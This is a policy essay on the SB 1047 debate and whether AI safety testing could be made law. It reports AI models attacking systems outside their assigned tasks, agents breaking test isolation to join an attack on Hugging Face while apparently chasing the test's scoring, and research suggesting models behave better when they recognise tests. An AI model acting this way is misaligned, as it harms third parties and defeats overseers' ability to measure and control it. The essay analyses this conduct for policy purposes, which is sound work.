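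Wiener was closer to the truth about the duties the bill would have placed on developers. If Congress had passed SB 1047 word for word, with the U.S. Attorney General and a federal board replacing their California counterparts, Kwon's arguments about expertise, talent, a patchwork of state laws and export controls would no longer have applied. His prediction of slower innovation might still have applied, but he didn't tie it to any particular requirement.

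Wiener then went too far in inferring that OpenAI "appears to acknowledge" that the core requirements for safety evaluations and shutdown were reasonable and workable. OpenAI's silence on those requirements was weak evidence that it agreed with them, especially since Kwon had offered to outline only "some of our key concerns". But OpenAI had repeatedly committed to safety evaluations, as Wiener said, and Kwon wrote that the federal commitments "reinforced our existing practices". If OpenAI was already testing its models for catastrophic risks, a law requiring those tests would have added less to its costs than Kwon's warnings implied.

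Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally deal with the problem, but he doubted that it would. He noted that Californians would have had no data privacy law if the state had waited for Congress. This is the biggest gap in Kwon's reasoning. Kwon compared SB 1047 with a coherent federal system that did not exist, but Newsom would have to choose between signing the bill and leaving the law as it was. To defend a veto, Kwon needed to show that waiting was better than having a state law in the meantime. He might have argued that a California law would be hard to displace later or would ease the pressure on Congress, but he made neither argument.

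Wiener called the warning about companies leaving California a "tired argument" that the industry had also used against the state's privacy law. SB 1047 applied to companies that did business in California, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its headquarters out of the state. Kwon had warned about engineers and entrepreneurs leaving, but they would have had less reason to move if their employers stayed.

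The reply doesn't fully address Lofgren's other fear, that companies would keep their models out of the state. She cited Meta's decision that July to withhold an advanced model from the European Union because of its rules. Wiener had told her that a developer could avoid the bill only by giving up all business in the world's fifth-largest economy. Giving up that business to avoid a safety plan would be very expensive, although a company that publishes its models for free has less revenue at stake in any one state.

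### The letter from two former employees

On August 22, former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. Kokotajlo had worked on policy. Saunders had spent three years on the technical staff, as he told a Senate subcommittee the following month (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). They wrote in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) that they had resigned because they lost trust that OpenAI would develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly", and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" that it opposed the bill.

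Much of their letter was about OpenAI's conduct. They wrote that the company had told them to sign away the right to criticize it or lose millions of dollars in equity, and that it had suffered a major security breach despite claiming to have strict controls. They also accused it of allowing the release of GPT-4 in India against its own safety procedures.

Public documents support parts of this account. In a letter to Altman published two weeks earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described the Indian episode as a test inside Microsoft's Bing search engine in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model (Senator Warren's office, 2024). Microsoft at first denied the test and later admitted it. Warren and Trahan also noted that OpenAI had since promised to stop using and enforcing its non-disparagement clauses. Employees had won that change through public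 pressure, which may explain why Saunders and Kokotajlo cared so much about the bill's whistleblower protections. They argued that an AI company's staff will be the first to know if it is doing something seriously unsafe.

They answered Kwon on four points:

- The federal efforts he cited did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.
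- California could not wait for Congress, and if Congress did act, it could preempt the state law.
- AI developers had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in their voluntary commitments.
- Fears of a mass exodus were "contrived", and OpenAI had made a similar threat about the European Union's AI Act.

Their best point is about preemption. A state law would not have prevented a better federal one, so Kwon's choice between state and federal law becomes a question of timing. Their claim that Congress had "explicitly said" it would not pass meaningful regulation is weaker, because the news report they linked to was about Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, who could not speak for both chambers. The European comparison was also premature, since the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

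Saunders and Kokotajlo disliked some of the amendments that Anthropic had obtained, but credited the company with raising specific concerns, asking for changes and then judging the result. They wrote that OpenAI, by contrast, had chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses". The two companies' methods did differ, since Kwon's letter contains no proposal that Wiener could have put into the bill. Saunders and Kokotajlo also suggested that OpenAI wasn't arguing in good faith, which is harder to establish because a company can sincerely want federal regulation and also benefit from the delay.

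### Altman's testimony in 2023

Saunders and Kokotajlo's charge against Altman, their former boss, drew the most attention. They wrote that he had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Their main evidence was his appearance before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023.

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called it vital for AI companies to meet suitable safety standards. He wanted them to carry out "internal and external testing prior to release" and publish the results. To ensure this, he proposed that the U.S. government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities.

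Altman went further when senators questioned him. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported him saying that if he could write the rules, he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would also be able to revoke licenses. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the law should require a license for tools like OpenAI's, and Altman answered, "We've been calling for this." When Graham asked whether people harmed by AI could sue the company that made it, Altman said companies needed to have "clear responsibility".

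SB 1047 would have required less than this in several ways. Developers would not have needed a license or an official's permission to release a model. They would have had to record their test results but publish only a redacted safety plan and audit report. Wiener had made the same comparison in his letter to Lofgren, calling licensing an "overly invasive approach" that Altman had recommended and the bill avoided.

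But Altman had proposed that a "U.S. or global agency", rather than a state agency, issue the licenses, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* quoted him as saying that the United States should lead but that "to be effective we do need something global". Kwon's preference for federal regulation was therefore consistent with the testimony, a point Saunders and Kokotajlo left out. They also quoted Altman's promise to "aggressively support all regulation", but he made it in a 2015 email, before OpenAI existed. The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

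OpenAI changed its position more on what the federal government should do. In 2023, Altman wanted the government to consider licenses and mandatory testing. In 2024, Kwon asked for "a clear set of AI policies" and praised an executive order and three bills, none of which would have required a license. He did not repeat Altman's proposal or say why OpenAI no longer made it. OpenAI could have answered the accusation of hypocrisy much more easily if Kwon had asked Congress for a licensing agency while opposing California's bill.

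"We strongly disagree with the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047," an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider in response to the former employees (*Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2024). The spokesperson referred the outlet to Kwon's letter but did not identify what the former employees had got wrong. They were right that OpenAI opposed the bill, so OpenAI was presumably objecting to what they said about its motives or its support for federal rules. Kwon's letter addresses federal rules in general but never mentions the testimony.

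## How near the catastrophic risks were

Kwon and Amodei both took seriously the idea that AI could help someone cause mass casualties, but only Amodei estimated when it might happen. In Anthropic's August letter, he told Newsom that the company's work with biodefense and cyber experts showed a trend toward "the potential for serious misuses in the coming years", perhaps in as little as one to three. He gave that range twice but cited no data for it. In OpenAI's letter, Kwon did not say whether any existing model was dangerous.

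Amodei predicted that serious misuse would become possible, so he could be right even if no misuse occurred. He also hedged the timing with "perhaps" and "as little as", which allowed for a later date. Taken at face value, his range was August 2025 to August 2027.

### Two meanings of "hypothetical"

In July, Dempsey had written for Anthropic that existing systems were "in most cases not yet capable of such harm" and that catastrophes were "still hypothetical", meaning that none had happened yet. He saw a strong likelihood that AI would soon be capable of causing one. Two weeks later, Lofgren also called the risks hypothetical, but she meant that nobody had produced good evidence of the danger.

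In the letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, she supported this with a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who concluded that existing research was insufficient to measure how much risk open models add beyond that of older technology. That is a reason for more research, but it doesn't show that the added risk is small.

Democrats on the House Science Committee later sent another letter, to the Assembly speaker, complaining of a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. To prevent AI-assisted weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. This is a serious alternative, because even someone with perfect instructions must obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. It is less useful against cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer.

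Andreessen Horowitz called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil" and argued that federal law already prohibited making such weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker, while SB 1047 was meant to make developers take precautions before an attack. The firm also warned that the bill would soon cover many start-ups, because the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. Growth that fast is also a reason to doubt that tests of 2024 models showed much about 2026 models.

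Bengio and colleagues rejected the charge that the bill rested on "science fiction scenarios". They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but saw a real possibility of catastrophic risks emerging "within years, rather than decades". They added that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That argument is weak because companies have to pay for compliance whether or not the risks are real.

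### Where Amodei's range came from

Amodei had made a similar forecast to a Senate subcommittee a year earlier, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023). Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people use biology to cause harm. Some of the steps require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The researchers found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years, unless developers added suitable safeguards.

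He based this on the pace of AI progress. He estimated a model's power roughly by multiplying three things:

- the number of chips used in training, which was growing two to five times a year
- the speed of the chips, which was doubling every one to two years
- the efficiency of the training methods, which was doubling every year

Multiplying these rates gives growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times over two years. Amodei did not say how much more power a model would need before it could supply the missing steps, so the calculation supports a prediction of "soon" much better than a prediction of a particular year.

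Amodei's 2023 forecast ranged from July 2025 to July 2026. The range he gave Newsom, August 2025 to August 2027, was close to the old one but allowed about an extra year at the end. Anthropic had not published the biology study. Amodei offered senators private briefings and said that the officials who had already received one found the results "disquieting". Keeping the study private was reasonable, because a detailed account of what AI could and couldn't do would help an attacker, but it meant that skeptics such as Lofgren could not check the results.

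### What the companies' tests showed in 2024

Both companies had published test results by the time they wrote to California, but neither cited them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and the other fifty had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone received five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, and outside experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

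With GPT-4, the biologists scored an average of 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain both. But with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could detect only very large effects. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) thought this conclusion might overstate what the researchers had shown, and made the same criticism of a more reassuring study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

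OpenAI's researchers also noticed that participants found detailed protocols online more easily than expected. If the information is already available, a chatbot adds less by repeating it. But then the main obstacle is a lack of practical skill, and a written test can't show whether a chatbot helps people overcome it.

Anthropic published its results in March. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) covers three kinds of danger, which the company tested on a version of its largest model, Claude 3 Opus, that refused fewer requests:

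- **Biology:** Anthropic would have investigated further if the model had improved non-experts' accuracy by more than 25 percent over Google alone. It found a "minor uplift" without safeguards, for which it gave no figure, and none with them.
- **Cyberattacks:** The model scored 30 percent on one expert task, but only after substantial hints. Without hints, it made no meaningful progress on any of them.
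- **Acting alone:** The model failed at least three of five tasks, which included stealing users' access keys and writing a program that spreads itself to undefended computers.

Based on tests of the Claude 3 models, Anthropic rated them AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), one level below the one at which its policy required much stronger protections. It acknowledged that the tests did not fully rule out catastrophic risk.

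OpenAI released its risk ratings for GPT-4o in August, the same month as the two letters. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that OpenAI tested the model on 172 exercises from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each. GPT-4o solved 19 percent of the high-school exercises, none of the college ones and 1 percent of the professional ones. It also failed in all 100 trials that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. OpenAI rated it "Low" for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy, and "Medium" only for persuasion.

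These results support Lofgren's view of the models of August 2024, and they don't show the steep trend that Amodei described. Claude 3 Opus did better than its predecessor on one new biology test but worse on others, so Anthropic thought it might not have drawn out the model's full abilities. Amodei's forecast therefore depended on unpublished work and on his confidence that AI would keep improving quickly. Lofgren's position had a similar weakness, because poor results from one generation of models couldn't show that the next two would be safe.

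The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes an international scientific report, led by Bengio, on the dilemma that acting on limited evidence may produce useless rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to act. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Amodei had referred to this kind of evidence but had not supplied it.

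### Biology: precautions and a laboratory trial

The companies began to treat their models as possibly dangerous before Amodei's range began. In May 2025, nine months after his letter, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 rules, which are meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and their weights harder to steal (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

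Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the policy as allowing a higher standard than the company is sure it needs. This is weaker than a finding that the model was dangerous. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said much the same in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes one of Anthropic's tests. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, while another also used Claude without its safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The test was closer to a real project than OpenAI's half-hour tasks, but the participants still produced only documents. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually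 measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined how well such tests reflect an amateur's chances of making a real weapon.

In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biology as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Bengio and his colleagues had predicted that rejecting SB 1047 would look like a worse mistake "within a year", once more capable models arrived. The two companies' decisions support their view that the risk was rising, though neither company had shown that its system was actually that dangerous.

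The best direct test so far has been more reassuring. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory work modeled on the steps needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin.

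So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The models it tested were also a year old by the summer of 2026. Still, the result supports the members of Congress who thought physical obstacles mattered more than information. Amodei had predicted that AI might supply the missing knowledge, but someone who has all the knowledge can still fail in the lab.

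In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In July, the company treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help synthesize known weapons but not novel ones. SB 1047's definition of critical harm didn't require a novel weapon. If Anthropic's assessments are right, the potential for serious biological misuse arrived within Amodei's range, though perhaps only for skilled groups so far.

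### Cyberattacks: from exercises to real networks

The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Claude carried out most of the operation, people stepped in at a few important points, and the attackers broke into a small number of their targets. The report came 15 months after Amodei's letter and described actual misuse, which went beyond what he had predicted.

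The account came from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its warnings were right and that it could catch attackers. Independent tests are consistent with the account. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No staff were defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could successfully attack a well-protected company. But GPT-4o had struggled with college-level exercises less than two years earlier.

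OpenAI's ratings changed just as quickly. It first treated a model as "High" for cyberattacks in February 2026. On September 1, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the top level. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had reserved that level for abilities such as finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had revised its framework since rating GPT-4o "Low", so the two ratings aren't on exactly the same scale, but the revision can't explain most of the change.

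The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) also reported that, in AISI's tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra made unrequested attacks on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. By late 2026, Dempsey's warning about models acting destructively on their own looked at least as relevant as Amodei's warning about misuse.

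### Real incidents and critical harm

No publicly known incident has met SB 1047's definition of critical harm. The table compares three of the most serious incidents with the kind of critical harm each most resembles.

| Incident | Closest kind of critical harm | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, reported in November 2025 | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Known casualties or damage on the required scale |
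| Intrusions by Claude models during tests, disclosed in July 2026 | Criminal conduct by a model with little human oversight | The required scale |
| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Criminal conduct by a model with little human oversight | The required scale |

Some targets of the espionage campaign might have counted as critical infrastructure, but stealing information from a network is different from shutting it down. Stolen information can be worth a great deal, so a lawyer could argue about whether the damage reached $500 million, though nobody has published an estimate that high.

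The second incident resulted from badly configured safety tests. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations, and Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package that one of the models made had run on 15 systems.

The Hugging Face breach is the closest match in kind to the harms described in the bill. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated without permission during a hacking test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. A person who deliberately broke into a company's systems would be committing a crime, so the agents' conduct could fall under the bill's third category even without proof that they had intentions. But published accounts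 don't describe mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

The incidents also fall short of the threshold in the July 2025 version of SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that version defined catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

These comparisons can understate the danger of such breaches. Damage depends partly on what an attacker wants, and METR thought the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The same skills could do far more harm if used against a hospital network or a power company. Damage of $500 million is also not unusually high for a cyberattack. The NotPetya malware caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017, by a White House estimate, without help from AI.

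### What would settle the forecast by August 2027

Amodei's forecast about cyberattacks, as he stated it, had come true by October 2026. Models could carry out much of a serious attack, and someone had used one to do so. Only a surprising correction to the evidence would change this conclusion, such as a finding that Anthropic had greatly exaggerated Claude's part in the espionage campaign and that the later test results don't apply to real networks.

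Amodei's forecast about biology is still unresolved. The most useful evidence would be a larger version of the trial by Hong and colleagues, using the best models of 2026 or 2027 without their safeguards. If novices with AI completed the work several times as often as novices with only the internet, the forecast would be hard to dispute. If a trial large enough to detect even a modest benefit found none, Amodei would have been wrong about novices. Researchers would then need a separate trial with trained biologists, because Anthropic's more recent warnings concern well-resourced groups.

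A catastrophe before August 2027 would confirm the danger only if investigators could show that AI had materially contributed to it. Three years without one after Amodei's letter would be evidence against the most alarming estimates, but would hardly help distinguish a yearly risk of 1 percent from one of 5 percent. If the chance of a critical harm had been 10 percent in each of those years, there would still have been a 73 percent chance of getting through all three without one. At 30 percent a year, that chance falls to 34 percent.

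Safeguards make the forecast even harder to test. Amodei's 2023 forecast applied to a world without suitable safeguards, and both companies have since added protections to the models they consider dangerous. If nobody uses AI to make a biological weapon by August 2027, the reason may be that the models couldn't help, that the safeguards worked or that nobody capable seriously tried. Records of blocked requests could help tell these explanations apart, especially if the companies let outside investigators examine what users were trying to do and how far they got.

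## Whether safety testing was ready to be written into law

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their 2024 tests voluntarily, and each company chose what to measure and when to stop. SB 1047 would have made testing for catastrophic risk a legal duty. A court might then have had to decide whether a developer had tested its model well enough, while developers were still working out how to run such tests.

### Testing duties without a list of tests

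The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) regulates the process of testing, but doesn't specify any test or a score at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

| Stage | Duty | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Write a testing procedure into the SSP | 22603(a)(3) |
| Before use or release | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm | 22603(b)(1) |
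| Before use or release | Record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them | 22603(b)(2) |
| Every year from 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | 22603(e) |

The SSP had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model, including fine-tuning, access to new tools and the removal of safeguards. If a chatbot had learned to refuse questions about nerve agents, for example, the developer had to consider what it could do once someone had trained the refusals away. The SSP also had to address the possibility that people would use the model to create another dangerous model.

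The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and reported on how the developer had complied, where it had failed and whether the staff in charge of compliance had real authority. Audits would have had to follow "best practices for auditors" from the start, and GovOps's binding rules once it issued them. The sentence that binds auditors to those rules mistakenly cites subdivision (d) of section 11547.6, which covers computing thresholds, instead of subdivision (e), which covers the audit rules. A judge would probably have disregarded the error. The lack of experienced auditors was a bigger problem, since Anthropic could still find no mature system of independent evaluators in 2026.

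The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June version of the bill, describes the testing duties as "basic risk assessments." That fairly describes the duty to look for danger. But the bill also banned the use or release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so developers needed tests that correctly identified such models.

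### How much a clean result proves

When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could copy itself and survive without help, the model failed in all 100 trials. If the trials were independent, that result makes a success rate above about 3 percent unlikely, because a model that succeeded 3 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row:

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

Ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials. A company can run that many trials of a short computer exercise, but hardly of a task that takes hours and needs an expert to grade it.

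The result also holds only for the way the company ran the test. A model that solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts has about a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. For an attacker who can keep trying and can recognize success, the model is therefore much more capable than its single-attempt score suggests. Better instructions or software can raise the score further, and a tester never knows whether an attacker will find a method the company missed.

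The day after Newsom's veto, Atoosa Kasirzadeh published *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), which applied the social science concepts of reliability and validity to this problem. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Kasirzadeh concentrated on the first version of Anthropic's policy and found six problems, including numerical thresholds without a rigorous justification, the limits of red-teaming (having people play the attacker) and the lack of a way to hold a developer accountable for rating a dangerous model as safe. She also pointed out that several models might together cause a catastrophe that testing each one separately would miss.

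SB 1047's record-keeping duty would have let outsiders repeat a safety test to check whether its result was reliable. It would have done little to establish whether the test was valid, because a test can give the same result every time without measuring what it is meant to measure. Invalid tests would have had to be addressed under the bill's standard of reasonable care, and a judge applying that standard would have depended on expert witnesses from a field with few settled answers.

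### Anthropic's evidence from using its own policy

Of the two companies, only Anthropic told lawmakers how such testing worked in practice. In its July letter, Dempsey reported that the company's policy had been effective over two product launches, but that the first use had "uncovered many ambiguities".

Both statements can be true, but the second matters more for a law. When Anthropic's staff found an unclear passage in the company's policy, they could ask the people who wrote it, including the chief executive, and then change it. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General and a judge might have had to interpret such a passage after a dispute began. Anthropic also believed in its policy, so its success is weak evidence of how well a reluctant company would test.

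Dempsey's objection to specifying every test before training was also reasonable. Training takes months, and in that time researchers may discover a new way around a model's safeguards. The model may also turn out to have an ability nobody planned to test.

By August, lawmakers had postponed the detailed record until shortly before release. In Anthropic's August letter, Amodei told Newsom that the company's fears about holding back innovation in a fast-changing field "have been greatly reduced". He did not discuss the new testing clauses one by one, but this is the closest statement in either letter to a claim that the duties had become practical.

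The final bill was less demanding about when to test than the companies' own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they typically scheduled evaluations during training as well as before and after release. SB 1047 required a plan before training and an assessment before use, but did not schedule any tests in between.

On October 15, 2024, two weeks after the veto, Anthropic published a revised policy and disclosed that it had not always followed the old one exactly. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late. The old policy had also been unclear about how to record changes to the tests. The model might have done slightly better on some tests if Anthropic had used standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these problems had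 posed at most a minimal risk.

The three-day delay was probably trivial. But SB 1047 required a developer to implement its SSP "as written", so a similar delay would have broken the law if the SSP had set the date. The state could not have fined the company without harm or an imminent threat, and a judge would have been very unlikely to grant an injunction over a finished test. The most likely consequence would have been an entry in the auditor's report. The weaker test techniques were a more serious problem because they could lead a company to underestimate a model even if it tested on schedule. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting both problems, though outsiders could not check whether its list was complete.

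### What OpenAI's silence was worth

In his letter to Wiener, Kwon didn't say whether developers could carry out the tests. ThePrint reported OpenAI's view that the bill created an uncertain legal environment. That complaint could cover testing, since a developer that doesn't know what counts as an adequate test can't know whether it has obeyed the law, but Kwon did not make that argument.

Wiener read Kwon's silence as apparent agreement with the requirements, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose first version was already public, was better evidence. In it, OpenAI promised to build and keep improving evaluations for catastrophic risk, and to publish a scorecard of a model's risk levels before and after safeguards. The framework also called for "science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". It provided for outside auditors to repeat the tests or review the methods,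 though OpenAI would choose how often.

Wiener could fairly conclude from those promises that OpenAI considered such testing possible and worth doing. But OpenAI had not agreed that a court should judge the quality of its tests, and a company may want to improve its methods without having to defend each version to a state official. So Wiener could fairly say that OpenAI claimed to do most of what the bill required, but not that it agreed that those requirements should be law.

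In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. According to one employee, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. An OpenAI representative told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests in a week, which was enough time but "not the best way to do it". OpenAI denied cutting corners. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that safety staff had not had time to double-check their work, and that a later analysis found the model too persuasive by the company's own standards.

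Much of this came from unnamed employees, who may have had their own quarrels with management. The one-week figure is more reliable because it came from OpenAI's side. It also weakens the claim that no one could do the tests, since the staff did run them and mainly lacked time. SB 1047 set no minimum period for testing, but a court judging reasonable care could have considered how rigorous the developer's evaluation was. A company that rushed through a covered model's tests in one week would have had to explain why.

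OpenAI later accepted some legal duties in this area. In May 2026, it published a document (OpenAI, 2026) explaining how its practices matched California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document shows that by then the company could describe its safety work in terms a regulator could use, but not that it was ready to do so in August 2024.

### Better models, weaker tests

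In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately hiding information that mattered to a task, and then tested them on more than 180 scenarios in 26 sets of tests. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

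But the models' written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to make the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made the models less aware. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests and behaving better during them.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but never when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, the developer will measure a rate of only 2 percent. SB 1047 would have required records detailed enough to replicate the tests, but replication would not have corrected the error, because the model would recognize the tests again.

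Other tests became too easy. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. That length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

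METR's measure concerns general ability, so reaching its limit doesn't mean a model is dangerous, but it does create a problem for any rule that depends on the number. If a developer had promised to stop training at 40 hours, nobody could have reliably determined whether a model had reached that point. Under SB 1047, the developer could have amended its SSP to use a better test. If the legislature had written the 40-hour limit into the statute, the state would have had to amend the law.

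Testing itself then caused harm. The Hugging Face breach and the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the earliest of them in April, all happened during evaluations.

SB 1047 was not well designed for accidents of this kind. It exempted "reasonable evaluation," as Anthropic had requested, so the required assessment and the ban on using unreasonably risky models did not apply to the evaluations themselves.

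The developer's duties on security, shutdown, reasonable care and incident reports would still have covered them. A state lawyer could also have argued that a hacking test that accidentally allowed internet access was not a "reasonable" evaluation.

After incidents with a model built to work on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and based new evaluations on what had gone wrong. It concluded that evaluations are most useful when their tasks match the mix and length of tasks in real use, and found that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in practice. Developers could hardly have written these tests before training, because the tests were based on failures nobody had yet seen.

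### Fixed rules or outside checks

Dempsey argued that immature science was a reason for the state not to write detailed rules, and changes in testing after 2024 largely support him. A legislator choosing tests in August 2024 might well have included persuasion, the only category in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o above "Low". Eight months later, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI for removing persuasion from the dangers its framework covered. A list of hacking exercises from that summer would have ended up almost as outdated, because the exercises soon became too easy for models.

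Researchers working on more ambitious methods shared his caution. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), published the month after the veto, concluded that the field needed more research before it could establish best practices, and that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities.

But immature tests also leave more to the judgment of whoever runs them, who must decide how many attempts to allow, whether to count a near miss and when the team has tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. If the company makes these decisions alone, it makes them with a launch date in mind. A second laboratory can often check the result of an established medical test, but when the method is new, how someone ran the test matters as much as the score, which is a good reason to have an outsider watch.

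Amodei made part of this argument to Newsom, writing that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence" to companies' safety plans. A company can also dismantle its internal checks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported in September 2026 that the team was the third safety group OpenAI had broken up, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Moving safety staff into research teams may put them closer to the decisions that matter, but it also makes it harder for them to disagree with the people launching the product, a problem outside auditors don't have.

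Outside auditors can do much of their work even though the science of safety testing is immature. They can check that a developer ran the tests it promised, on the right version of the model and for the planned length of time. They can also check whether a hacking test was connected to the internet and compare the published results with the complete records. Such checks could have revealed Anthropic's late evaluation and OpenAI's compressed schedule, and might have caught the badly configured tests of 2026. Auditors would have much less basis for certifying that a model is safe because it passed a test.

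SB 1047 would have required auditors to make both kinds of judgment, because they had to report on whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether it had followed its plan. The argument against fixed rules applies strongly to the July version, which required developers to settle on their tests before training. It applies much less to the final bill, which required testing, records and an audit but let the company choose the tests. Those requirements were ready to become law, but the ban on unreasonably risky models was less ready, because it could require information about risk that the available tests did not provide.

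A yearly audit would also have been slow. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a company might have developed several models between audits. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. If the companies keep those promises, outsiders will see more of their testing, and see it earlier, than SB 1047 would have required.

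### Safety cases before training continues

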